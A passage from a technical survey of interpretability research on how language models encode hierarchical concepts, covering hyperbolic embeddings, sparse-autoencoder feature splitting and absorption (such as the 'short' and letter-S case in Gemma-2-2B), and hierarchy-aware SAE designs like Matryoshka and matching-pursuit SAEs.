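| Gemma3-4B | 73.7 | 77.8 | 79.5 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.8 | 88.3 | 85.2 | 87.0 |

The gains are consistent on average, but HypLoRA scored lower than LoRA on MAWPS, one of the four arithmetic sets, in five of the six models. HypLoRA also has a curvature setting that LoRA lacks, and changing its starting value lowered Gemma3-4B's arithmetic score from 77.8 to 75.8, a loss of about half its advantage over LoRA. No other group appears to have published a replication.

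It is also unclear that hierarchy is the reason for the gains. If HypLoRA enters and leaves hyperbolic space through the standard maps at the centre, its correction points in exactly the same direction as BAx, and only the length differs. For a curvature of −1 and an input of length r, the new length is

$$\operatorname{arsinh}\!\left(\lVert BAx\rVert\,\frac{\sinh r}{r}\right)$$

If BA shrinks every vector to a tenth of its length, an input of length 1 gets a correction of 0.117 instead of 0.1, and an input of length 6 gets 3.70 instead of 0.6. Yang and colleagues attribute the gains to terms that depend on the input's length, and argue that these terms capture hierarchy. But a flat method could also scale its corrections by length. Running LoRA with that scaling would show whether the gains require hyperbolic space or just larger corrections for longer vectors.

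### Language models built in hyperbolic space

In *HELM*, He, Anand and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which every layer works in hyperbolic space, and compared them with flat models of the same size trained on the same 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. On five multiple-choice benchmarks, the hyperbolic models averaged 24.0% to 24.9% accuracy, and the flat ones 22.8% to 23.9%.

CommonsenseQA has five answer choices per question and the other benchmarks generally have four, so guessing would average about 24%. All the models are therefore at or near chance accuracy, and one-point differences are weak evidence of what either kind of model has learned. Prediction loss on held-out text would be more informative for models this small.

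Better-controlled comparisons come from vision-language models, which match images with captions. *How Hyperbolic Are Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models?* (Byrman, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied four hyperbolic designs. Each applies an exponential map to the output of a flat network and uses losses that place general items nearer the centre. In all four, the learned curvature fell to the lowest value the code allowed, 0.1, within the first tenth of training. At that curvature, two points at distance 1 from the centre in perpendicular directions are 1.426 apart, compared with 1.414 in flat space.

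Byrman and colleagues then deleted the map from the trained models. Average classification scores changed by less than 0.1 points and retrieval scores by at most 0.23. They also trained flat versions from scratch with the same losses. The flat models had better average scores in 6 of 8 classification comparisons and 7 of 8 retrieval comparisons, and they placed items at the same distances from the centre. With one training run per model, these small leads don't show that the flat models are better, but they did no worse overall.

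*HyperVis* (2026) compared a flat version with a hyperbolic one. The two scored within 0.22 points of each other on GQA, which tests question answering about images, but on SugarCrepe, which tests compositional understanding, the flat version scored 75.4% and the hyperbolic version 79.9%. The paper attributes this gap to entailment cones collapsing in flat space. But Ganea and colleagues, and later Byrman and colleagues, trained flat cones that worked, so the gap may be partly due to the design of this flat version.

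### How to tell a curved tree from a flat one

For a model with an explicit hyperbolic step, the experiment by Byrman and colleagues settles whether the model uses hyperbolic geometry by removing the step and then training an otherwise identical flat model. This experiment can't be run on an ordinary language model, which has no such step. The order of an ordinary model's distances can't settle the question either, because a flat tree and a hyperbolic tree both place "dog" closer to "cat" than to "robin". The two trees do differ in their lengths and angles.

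Put the root at the centre of each space, and let every step down the tree have length 3 and leave at a right angle to the line from the root. In flat space, a child of a node at (3, 0) sits at (3, 3). In hyperbolic space with curvature −1, the child is 5.31 from the root, in a direction only 5.7 degrees from its parent's. If we write each position as an ordinary vector with that length and direction, the two trees look like this:

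| | Flat tree | Hyperbolic tree |
|---|---|---|
| Vector lengths at depths 1, 2 and 3 | 3.00, 4.24, 5.20 | 3.00, 5.31, 7.62 |
| Cosine of the parent's vector and the child–parent difference | 0 | 0.97 |

In the hyperbolic tree, a child lies in almost the same direction from the origin as its parent, so hierarchical orthogonality fails badly. The cosine between the parent's vector and the step from parent to child moves back towards 0 when steps are shorter or curvature is weaker, so its size also indicates how much curvature the model uses.

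The near-zero cosines that Park and colleagues and Shang and colleagues found favour a flat arrangement of the tree, but less strongly than they seem to, because the dot products also average out to zero in a curved one if the parent's vector is an average over its children's words. A fair test would take the parent's vector from separate words, measure everything from the root rather than the average token, and match parents and children for frequency.

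The number of dimensions a probe needs gives an independent check on whether a model uses hyperbolic geometry. Ten hyperbolic dimensions can hold the WordNet nouns, while the exact flat construction needs one dimension per edge. One could fit flat and hyperbolic probes of 5, 10, 50 and 500 dimensions to the same hidden states and score them on whole branches left out of the fit. If the model represents its hierarchy in a low-dimensional hyperbolic space, the small hyperbolic probes should do well. If every edge has its own direction, both kinds of probe should need hundreds of dimensions. Running the same probes on two noisy artificial trees, one embedded in flat space and one in hyperbolic space, would show whether the method can tell them apart.

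## How sparse autoencoders split and absorb hierarchical features

Most of the methods so far start from a chosen concept, such as mammal, and estimate a vector for it from a list of examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a dictionary of vectors from a model's hidden states alone, and researchers then read the texts that activate each entry to work out what it stands for. If a model has separate directions for animal and mammal, the dictionary should ideally contain both. Often, though, an SAE learns an entry that looks like the general concept but doesn't respond to some of the concept's members.

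### What an SAE optimises

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a hidden state x into a list of activations, one for each latent, and the decoder rebuilds x as a weighted sum of dictionary vectors:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat x = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The function σ sets negative values to zero, and $d_i$ is the dictionary vector of latent i. A latent fires when its activation is above zero. Training minimises the sum of a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty:

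$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) describe the main variants in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. The oldest penalty is the L1 norm, the sum of the activations. An SAE could shrink that sum by making its dictionary vectors longer, so training usually fixes their length at one. JumpReLU SAEs penalise the number of active latents instead, and TopK SAEs have no penalty but keep only the k largest activations for each input.

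A sparse autoencoder's latents form a flat list that doesn't represent the fact that every mammal is an animal. If each of the eight concepts on the WordNet chain from dog to animal had its own latent, the word "dog" would activate all eight, and the sparsity penalty would apply to each, even though being a dog implies the other seven.

### One latent becomes several

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs of different sizes on the same one-layer language model. The smallest had 512 latents, and one of them fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. An SAE with 4,096 latents had three for base64. One fired mostly on letters, one mostly on digits, and one on strings that encode readable text. An SAE with 16,384 latents had many more for base64.

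The division between letters and digits reflects a difference in what the model predicts. After a single digit, the next token is unlikely to be another digit, because the tokenizer would have merged the two. Bricken and colleagues called this division of latents in larger dictionaries "feature splitting". They conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise. But the latents didn't divide like the branches of a tree, because some merged from one dictionary size to the next while others split.

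Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries approach such a set by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, one at a time. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. For example, a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", which had no counterpart in an SAE with 768 latents. If the reconstruction got worse, the latent repeated something the smaller SAE already represented.

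Larger dictionaries had a different problem. Many of their latents were mixtures of several features. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 dictionary vectors of a GPT-2 SAE. The second SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the dictionary vectors.

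The sparsity penalty can produce such mixtures even without a hierarchy. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and shape, is enough, and a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one active latent per input, so it has a lower penalty even though it contains no new information. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of basic features. They tested two small models and at most 98,304 latents, so they can't rule out that a much larger dictionary would reach such a list, but the example gives a reason to expect more combinations instead.

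### Why the parent latent falls silent

Splitting does little harm if the specific latents together cover what the general one covered, but absorption leaves a gap. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes the difference in terms of sets. In splitting, the inputs that activate the general latent are roughly the union of those that activate the specific latents, with little overlap among them. In absorption, the latent for the parent concept fails to fire on part of a child concept.

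A small calculation shows why training favours this. Let p and c be perpendicular unit vectors, where p is the parent's direction (say, animal) and c is what the child adds (say, mammal minus animal). Suppose a fifth of the inputs that contain p also contain c. One SAE has the dictionary vectors p and c, and another has p and the unit vector (p + c)/√2.

| Input | Share of parent's cases | Activations with p and c | Activations with p and (p + c)/√2 |
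|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.8 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| p + c | 0.2 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Average number of active latents | | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Average L1 norm | | 1.20 | 1.08 |

Both SAEs rebuild every input exactly, but the second has a lower penalty, whether the penalty counts active latents or adds up their activations. This holds for any lengths, because the hypotenuse of a right triangle is always shorter than the other two sides combined. The gap also grows with depth. A chain of eight perpendicular steps of length one has an L1 norm of 8 with separate latents and √8 ≈ 2.83 with a single latent for the sum.

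In the second SAE, the latent for p must stay silent on p + c. If it fired there too, the reconstruction would contain p twice. An encoder that does this reads the parent latent with the vector p − c and the other latent with √2 c:

$$(p-c)\cdot p = 1, \qquad (p-c)\cdot(p+c) = 1-1 = 0$$

$$\sqrt2\,c\cdot p = 0, \qquad \sqrt2\,c\cdot(p+c) = \sqrt2$$

The parent latent therefore responds to animals that aren't mammals, although its dictionary vector is exactly the animal direction.

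The second SAE's dictionary also fits hierarchical orthogonality, with p along the animal vector and (p + c)/√2 along the mammal vector. So an SAE could recover the geometry of the hierarchy while its encoder misclassifies the hierarchy's members.

If the parent never occurs without one of its children, the parent latent is unnecessary. Suppose every animal in the text were a mammal, a bird or a fish. Three latents, each representing the sum of the animal direction and one child's direction, would reconstruct every input with one active latent, and a latent for animal would never fire. The same reduction in active latents that causes absorption would then lead to complete splitting.

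### The toy experiment and its variations

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *A is for Absorption* and first tested it on artificial data. They made four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one feature fire only when a second did, in a fifth of the second feature's cases, as in the table. The SAE learned the absorbed solution for this pair and still recovered the two independent features.

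They also prove that absorption can grow gradually. If the parent latent's encoder direction is p − δc and the child's dictionary vector is c + δp, the reconstruction is perfect for every δ between 0 and 1, and the average L1 penalty in the example is 1.2 − 0.2δ. Their proof lets the child's dictionary vector grow longer than one. If its length is fixed at one, the L1 norm on p + c is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1. Training with an L1 penalty can therefore reach full absorption without the loss ever rising along the way.

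In real models, features vary in strength. When Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the parent feature, the parent latent sometimes still fired weakly on the child's inputs, which they call partial absorption. The latent's activation was 0.22 instead of 1 when both features were at full strength, and 0 when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. A milder form of absorption also appeared when the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, so the nesting doesn't have to be perfect. A BatchTopK SAE, which limits the number of active latents instead of penalising them, also absorbed the parent.

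### "Short" and the letter S

To study hierarchies in real models, Chanin and colleagues used the first letters of words, because the correct answers are unambiguous. The word "short" always starts with S, so "starts with S" is the parent feature and "short" is its child. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with several solved examples of the form "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and took the hidden state at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. They then looked for the latent that best matched the probe in Gemma Scope, the collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for this model.

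In an SAE for layer 3 with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 looked like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", where latent 1085 fired instead. Latent 1085 responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens. Its dictionary vector had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the hidden state.

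To check that the model uses this component, the researchers set latent 1085 to zero. The score of the correct letter fell sharply relative to the average of the other letters, and no other latent had a comparable effect. They then removed only the probe's direction from the latent's dictionary vector and repeated the test. Zeroing the latent now had little effect, so the model was getting the first letter of "short" from the part of latent 1085 that points along "starts with S".

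### Counting absorbed words

The researchers measured how often absorption occurs. They first allowed for ordinary splitting, in which several latents share a letter. In one SAE for layer 0, for example, one latent covered words with a lowercase "l" and another covered words with a capital "L". To find each letter's main latents, they added latents to a classifier one at a time and counted a new one as part of a split if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. Next they collected the words that the probe classified correctly but for which none of the letter's main latents activated. They counted a word as absorbed if the latent whose removal hurt the correct answer most had a cosine with the probe above 0.025 and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

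The cosine condition is weak. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions have a typical cosine of 0.021, and about one random direction in nine would pass. Chanin and colleagues describe the condition as a filter that takes little compute, and the absorbing latents they found mostly had cosines of 0.05 to 0.15. Identifying absorption depends mainly on the removal test.

They measured absorption in the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and in SAEs they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. All of the hundreds of SAEs they tested showed absorption. The rate was higher in larger and sparser SAEs, showed no clear pattern by layer, and varied widely between letters. In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, the blogger kubadvorak reproduced the test on layer 12 SAEs with about 16,000 latents and reports an average rate of 3.2%. The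 rate was 12.7% for an SAE with 22 active latents on average and 1.0% for one with 445.

Making an SAE less sparse greatly reduces absorption but also makes its latents less precise. Chanin and colleagues found that the first-letter latents of very sparse SAEs rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones, while those of dense SAEs caught more of the right words but also fired on many wrong ones. In the first half of the model, the best F1 scores came at about 25 to 50 active latents, and even there no SAE matched the probe.

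The rates also understate absorption because they exclude words where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction. The test stops working after layer 17 because by then the model has copied the first letter from the word to the position where it writes the answer, so removing a latent at the word has little effect.

### Trusting a latent as a detector

Researchers often label a latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly. For latent 6510, these would nearly all be words that start with S. Researchers can spot false alarms in such a list, but not misses such as "short", which never appear on it. Chanin and colleagues warn that this makes latents risky as detectors where every case matters, such as when looking for bias or deceptive behaviour.

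An absorption rate of a few per cent can still make a detector fail on whole groups of documents, because absorbed cases aren't scattered at random. Suppose a detector misses each relevant token independently with a probability of 10%. It would still flag a document with three relevant tokens 99.9% of the time. If it instead misses every token of one kind, and that kind makes up a tenth of all relevant tokens, it would flag none of the documents whose only relevant tokens are of that kind.

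Absorption also limits what one can change through a latent, because setting a latent to zero can't affect words on which it's already inactive. Chanin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2-2B name a different first letter by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on another. In the best SAEs this worked fairly well on average, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption may explain some of the failures, though the researchers didn't test that.

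A linear probe avoids the problem because its training data includes words like "short", but it needs labelled examples. Researchers turned to SAEs partly to find features nobody had thought to label, and there is no probe to reveal the gaps in those features.

### Later measurements

Researchers now usually measure absorption without removing latents. *AdaptiveK* (2025) describes projecting each latent's contribution onto the probe's direction and calculating what share of the concept comes from latents other than the main ones. The mean absorption fraction is the average of this share. The full absorption rate is stricter and counts only cases in which the main latents are inactive and a single other latent accounts for the concept. In the toy example of partial absorption, where the parent latent is at 0.22, the mean absorption fraction would be about 0.78 and the full absorption rate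 would be zero.

This version works at every layer and includes weak firing. However, it doesn't show that the model uses the contribution, so it could count some harmless overlaps between dictionary vectors as absorption. The two versions err in opposite directions.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Absorption got worse with size in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, which use nested dictionaries. The derivation predicts the general trend, because a larger dictionary has room for more specific latents, each of which can absorb its parent. But all the SAEs were trained on the same amount of data, and the larger ones may have needed more.

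A small dictionary doesn't solve the problem either. *Feature Hedging* (2025) studies SAEs with too few latents for the features in the data. If p and c from the earlier example have to share a single latent, the sparsity penalty no longer matters, and the best dictionary vector is the one that minimises reconstruction error, which lies between p and p + c. With c present in a fifth of the cases, this vector is tilted about 13 degrees from p towards c, and the average squared error is 0.153, compared with 0.2 for p alone. An "animal" latent in such an SAE would contain a little "mammal", and adding it to a hidden state would favour mammals over other animals. In the same example, an SAE with two latents recovers the parent's vector, but the parent latent doesn't fire when the child is present.

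Theoretical work suggests that more careful training wouldn't help much without changing the objective. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that hierarchical concepts create partial minima that show absorption. Training can get stuck at these points because changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone cannot lower the loss. In the paper's example, one latent responds only to Border Collies and another to the remaining three dog breeds. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet and concludes that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies".

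### From spelling to animals

kubadvorak points out that nearly all the measured rates come from first letters. Spelling is an unusual hierarchy, because each child is a single word and the parent, its first letter, has nothing to do with its meaning. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the measurement to families of concepts in GPT-2.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied WordNet families but use "absorption" for something else, the merging of several children into one parent latent. In their model, each child is the parent's vector of length one plus a perpendicular part of length α, and k children are active at once. Coding them separately costs λk and leaves no error. Coding only the parent costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. Merging is cheaper when

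$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With α = 1, the threshold is 2 for two active children and 1.33 for four. For one child there is no threshold, because one active child latent already reconstructs the input exactly. A word such as "dog" has only one active child at each level of the hierarchy, so this kind of merging wouldn't lower the loss there, but silencing the parent latent would.

Zhang and colleagues then compared dictionary vectors with directions for WordNet families in SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small open model. They measured how much better the dictionary matched a family's parent than its children, and correlated this gap with a proxy for the threshold. On families they hadn't used to design the test, the correlation was −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, far stronger than for families with randomly chosen children. They had switched to this measure after finding that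 their preregistered test, which scored single prompts, depended mainly on the size of the family. They also computed the family's direction differently at each layer, and at layer 11 the method from layer 6 did no better on real families than on random ones.

These results suggest that the dictionary vectors reflect WordNet's families, but they don't show whether a latent for animal fails to fire on "dog". One could test this by training a probe for animal on WordNet's words, finding the SAE latent that best matches it, and listing the animals on which the probe fires but the latent doesn't. If absorption works as it does for spelling, the listed animals should be the common ones, since they are the most likely to have their own latents.

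## Sparse autoencoders built for hierarchy

An SAE may struggle to tell apart separate vectors for animal, mammal and bird, because each child's vector contains the parent's. At the end of their 2025 paper, Park and colleagues proposed a dictionary of animal, mammal − animal and bird − animal instead, which would hold the same information in well-separated directions. In the earlier example, where mammal and bird have a cosine of 0.5, these three vectors are at right angles to each other.

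The sparsity penalty in an ordinary SAE favours the first dictionary over the second, because a hidden state at the mammal vector needs one active latent with the first and two with the second. Absorption arises in the same way. Researchers have therefore changed the training loss, the encoder or the structure of the dictionary. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) names as a precedent the tree-structured sparse coding of Jenatton and colleagues, which is older than SAEs for language models. That method uses a penalty to impose a hierarchy on which dictionary entries are active together.

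### Nested dictionaries

The best-known design changes only the loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and train several dictionaries at once, each containing the smaller ones like a Russian doll. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all of them:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m\in\{m_1,\dots,m_n\}} \lVert x-\hat x_m\rVert^2$$

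Here $\hat x_m$ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone. A further term, common in SAE training, keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive. For Gemma-2-2B, the sizes m were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents are used in all five reconstructions, while the last 35,000 or so are used only in the largest.

The previous section's example shows why this works against absorption. A parent direction p occurs alone in four fifths of cases and with a child direction c in the rest. If the inner dictionary contains only the parent latent and that latent doesn't fire on p + c, the inner reconstruction misses the whole input, whose squared length is 2, so the average error is 0.4. If the latent fires, the reconstruction misses only c, and the average error is 0.2. The full dictionary reconstructs everything in both cases, so the penalty for absorption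 comes from the inner error, which an ordinary SAE's loss doesn't include.

Bussmann and colleagues also found the effect in a small transformer trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the latent for female words no longer fired on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a latent for "Lily", but its latent for female words still fired on "Lily".

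The table compares Matryoshka SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with BatchTopK SAEs trained on the same data. Both have 65,536 latents, with about 40 active per token.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | – | about 50% longer |

The two designs scored about the same when GPT-4o-mini judged how well a latent's description predicts when it fires. The loss in reconstruction quality is small, and with more active latents the language model predicted text about equally well from either reconstruction. The absorption test still covers only spelling. The nested loss orders the latents but doesn't arrange them in a tree, so researchers have to work out which late latent belongs to which early one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse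 Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee that training will find the same useful latents in another run or at another sparsity level.

### Hedging in the inner levels

The innermost dictionary is effectively a small SAE, so it mixes features that have to share a latent, as p and c did in the previous section. *Feature Hedging* calls this hedging and measures it in real models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing training, while an unextended copy trains on the same text. An old latent that contained part of a feature should shed that part once the feature has its own latent. The hedging degree is how far the old dictionary vectors moved along the directions of the new latents, relative to random directions.

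The SAEs tried on Gemma-2-2B had 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was much stronger at 4,096 latents and below, but every SAE showed some. In one case, a new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of this feature was for "rel", an attribute used for such links and for others, so the general latent had contained some of the specific one.

Bussmann and colleagues used an innermost level of 2,048 latents, which is in the range where hedging is strongest. Nesting therefore reduces absorption but makes hedging worse.

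Hedging requires only that features be correlated, not that they form a hierarchy. When two features in a toy model rarely occurred together, the single latent for one of them took on a negative component of the other. Sibling concepts also rarely occur together, since a word that names a mammal doesn't name a bird. A level with room for a mammal latent but not a bird latent would therefore tend to learn a mammal latent with a small negative bird component.

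Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's reading vector, and absorption subtracts some. The researchers therefore gave each level's loss a weight β so that the two effects could cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, giving the inner level zero weight produced absorption, using only the inner level's loss produced hedging, and β = 0.25 recovered the features almost perfectly.

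They then trained Matryoshka SAEs with five levels on Gemma-2-2B, with each level's weight a fixed multiple of the next larger level's. A multiple of about 0.75, which gives the innermost level a weight of 0.32, beat both the standard Matryoshka SAE and the ordinary SAE on sparse probing, feature splitting, and how cleanly a single concept can be removed. It also kept absorption low. Larger weights did better on a second test of concept removal, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They don't expect one set of weights to suit every latent, because the right balance depends on how often each child occurs with its parent.

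### One latent at a time

A different approach keeps the ordinary loss and changes the encoder. An ordinary encoder computes all activations at once from the same hidden state, so latents with similar vectors tend to fire together. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replaced it with matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing. It starts with the hidden state as the residual, which is the part still to be explained, and repeats three steps:

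1. Take the dot product of the residual with every dictionary vector, and choose the latent with the largest.
2. Use that dot product as the latent's activation.
3. Subtract the latent's contribution from the residual.

Suppose a dictionary has unit vectors for animal, plant and mammal − animal. Animal and plant have a cosine of 0.6, because both are living things, and mammal − animal is perpendicular to both. The input is twice the animal vector plus the mammal − animal vector.

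| Latent | Dot product with the input | After choosing animal | After choosing mammal − animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| plant | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| mammal − animal | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

An encoder that used these vectors directly and kept the two largest activations would choose animal and plant. Matching pursuit chooses animal, which also removes the overlap with plant, and then finds mammal − animal. (A trained ordinary encoder can learn better reading vectors, but with far more latents than dimensions it can't cancel every overlap.)

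The example works because the overlap is only within levels. Costa and colleagues call this conditional orthogonality, meaning that dictionary vectors from different levels have a dot product of zero, while vectors from the same level may overlap. They present this as a paraphrase of Park and colleagues' finding, but it fits only if the dictionary vectors are differences between concepts, such as mammal minus animal, because the full vectors for animal and mammal come from different levels and have a large cosine.

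Costa and colleagues also prove that the residual is orthogonal to the most recently chosen latent. For a unit vector d and a residual r, the new residual is r − (d·r)d, and its dot product with d is d·r − d·r = 0. This holds for any dictionary and any input, so it isn't evidence about the model. It doesn't make the chosen latents orthogonal to one another. For example, after choosing (1, 0) and leaving a residual of (0, 1), the algorithm would choose (0.6, 0.8) next if that were the remaining vector closest to the residual, although its cosine with (1, 0) is 0.6.

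Matching pursuit does not by itself rule out absorption. If the dictionary contains p and (p + c)/√2 and the input is p + c, the algorithm chooses the combined latent first. This leaves no residual, so the parent latent p does not fire. Experiments are needed to show what the algorithm learns in practice.

Costa and colleagues tested the matching pursuit SAE on artificial data with 20 concepts, made up of 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Ordinary and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed the parents but kept the similarity within levels. Matryoshka SAEs kept the levels apart but made siblings point away from each other. When the overlap within levels was low or moderate, only matching pursuit recovered both the hierarchy and the similarity within levels. When the overlap was high, it kept the hierarchy but lost some of the similarity. The data had exactly the structure that the method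 is designed for, so the test shows that the method can find conditional orthogonality, but not that language models have it.

The main tests on trained models used four vision models, where matching pursuit explained more variance than the other SAEs with the same number of active latents. Across the whole dictionary, its latents overlapped more than those of ordinary SAEs, but the latents that fired together overlapped less. Overlap here is the sum of the absolute values of a latent's cosines with the others. The lower overlap among latents that fire together is at least partly a consequence of the algorithm, which subtracts each direction before it looks for the next.

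Matching pursuit also lets one change the number of active latents after training. Each step lowers the squared length of the residual by (d·r)², so the error never rises, whereas TopK SAEs can get worse when one allows more latents than in training. But the steps run in sequence, and in its plain form the algorithm compares the residual with the whole dictionary at every step, so 40 active latents take 40 passes instead of one. Costa and colleagues don't claim that the design is better in general, and they note that it may suit flat or entangled features poorly.

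*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) applies a related idea to images. Its dictionary consists of text embeddings of named concepts rather than learned entries. As in Park and colleagues' proposal, concepts that describe how a WordNet category differs from its parent belong to the link between the two. The method builds on orthogonal matching pursuit, which, unlike plain matching pursuit, keeps the residual orthogonal to all the entries chosen so far. Because a person supplied the hierarchy, the method can explain an image in terms of WordNet but can't show whether the image model arranged its concepts that way by itself.

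### Child latents for every parent

The third design builds the tree into the dictionary. Its creators, Muchane, Richardson, Park and Veitch, include two of the researchers behind the original proposal. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, they attach a small SAE to every latent of an ordinary one. A hidden state goes through these steps:

1. The top-level SAE activates its 32 strongest latents, the parents.
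2. For each active parent, a learned matrix reduces the hidden state to 4 or 8 dimensions.
3. A small SAE in that space, with 16 or 64 child latents, activates at most one of them.
4. A second matrix maps the child's vector back to the full space.
5. The reconstruction adds up the contributions of all active parents and children.

A child's vector is added to its parent's, just as adding mammal − animal to animal gives mammal. Only one child per parent can be active at a time, which reflects the view of a category as a polytope in which each word sits at one corner. The loss also includes a tenth of the top level's reconstruction error, so the parents have to be useful without their children. The design resembles a Matryoshka SAE with two levels and a small weight on the inner one.

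In a hierarchical SAE, a child latent can fire only when its parent does, so it can't absorb the parent by firing in its place. Two top-level latents can still have this problem, because the top level is an ordinary SAE. In tests on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the hierarchical SAE showed less absorption than a standard one, and its absorption grew more slowly as the SAE got larger.

The child SAEs add little computation. For 2,304-dimensional activations and about 16,000 parents, the top-level encoder needs about 37 million multiplications per token. The child SAEs of 32 active parents add about 0.6 million, less than 2%, even though the dictionary gains more than 250,000 child latents. Muchane and colleagues report that an SAE with 64 children per parent matched the reconstruction of a standard SAE that used four times as much computation.

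However, the comparison isn't at equal sparsity. The hierarchical SAE can have up to 64 active latents per token, 32 parents and a child for each, while the standard SAE has 32, and more active latents would improve any SAE's reconstruction. Comparing it with a standard SAE that had 64 active latents would isolate the benefit of the hierarchy.

Muchane and colleagues also tested whether the latents depend on the language of the text. They translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token. The English and French versions of a passage shared on average 3.8 of the eight in the hierarchical SAE and 3.1 in the standard SAE. The French and Spanish versions shared 5.1 and 4.4. The improvement appeared for all six pairs of languages, but it is modest.

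The parent-child links in the learned tree aren't always "is a" relations. One parent latent fires on text about marriage, and its children fire on "divorce", "engagement" and "marriage", but a divorce isn't a kind of marriage. Another parent represents the Bay Area and has a child for Stanford. The children distinguish cases within a topic, which is a broader relation than the "is a" relation in WordNet.

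Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tree SAE* that firing patterns alone are a poor way to identify parents and children. The usual criterion is that the child fires only when the parent does, but a latent that fires on almost every token would qualify as a parent of almost any child. They add a condition on reconstruction, meant to tie the parent's and child's functions together, and report that their SAEs learn hierarchical pairs much better than existing designs.

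### Ordinary SAEs at larger sizes

Special designs may be unnecessary if ordinary SAEs only need to be larger. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a model builds its vectors from a fixed set of basic features, with at most K active on any input. They prove that, under certain conditions, SAEs recover more of these features as they grow, starting with the most common. A version of the theorem for hierarchies predicts that parent features that disappear at medium sizes return at larger ones.

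This seems to contradict the argument for absorption because the two assume different objectives. Peng and colleagues set a maximum number of active latents and don't reward an SAE for using fewer. In the earlier example, if two latents may be active, the dictionary of p and c and the absorbing dictionary both reconstruct every input exactly, so absorption brings no advantage. If only one may be active, only the absorbing dictionary reconstructs every input exactly. Under this objective, absorption comes from a limit that is too low, which fits Chanin and colleagues' finding that sparser SAEs absorb more. By this reasoning, the BatchTopK SAEs with an absorption rate of 0.49 may have had too few active latents for Gemma's hidden states.

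Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger sizes. They also tested how well the SAEs recovered hierarchies of prefixes, geography and species. Every level was recovered best at one of the two largest sizes, though in some cases recovery of parents fell before rising as the SAE grew.

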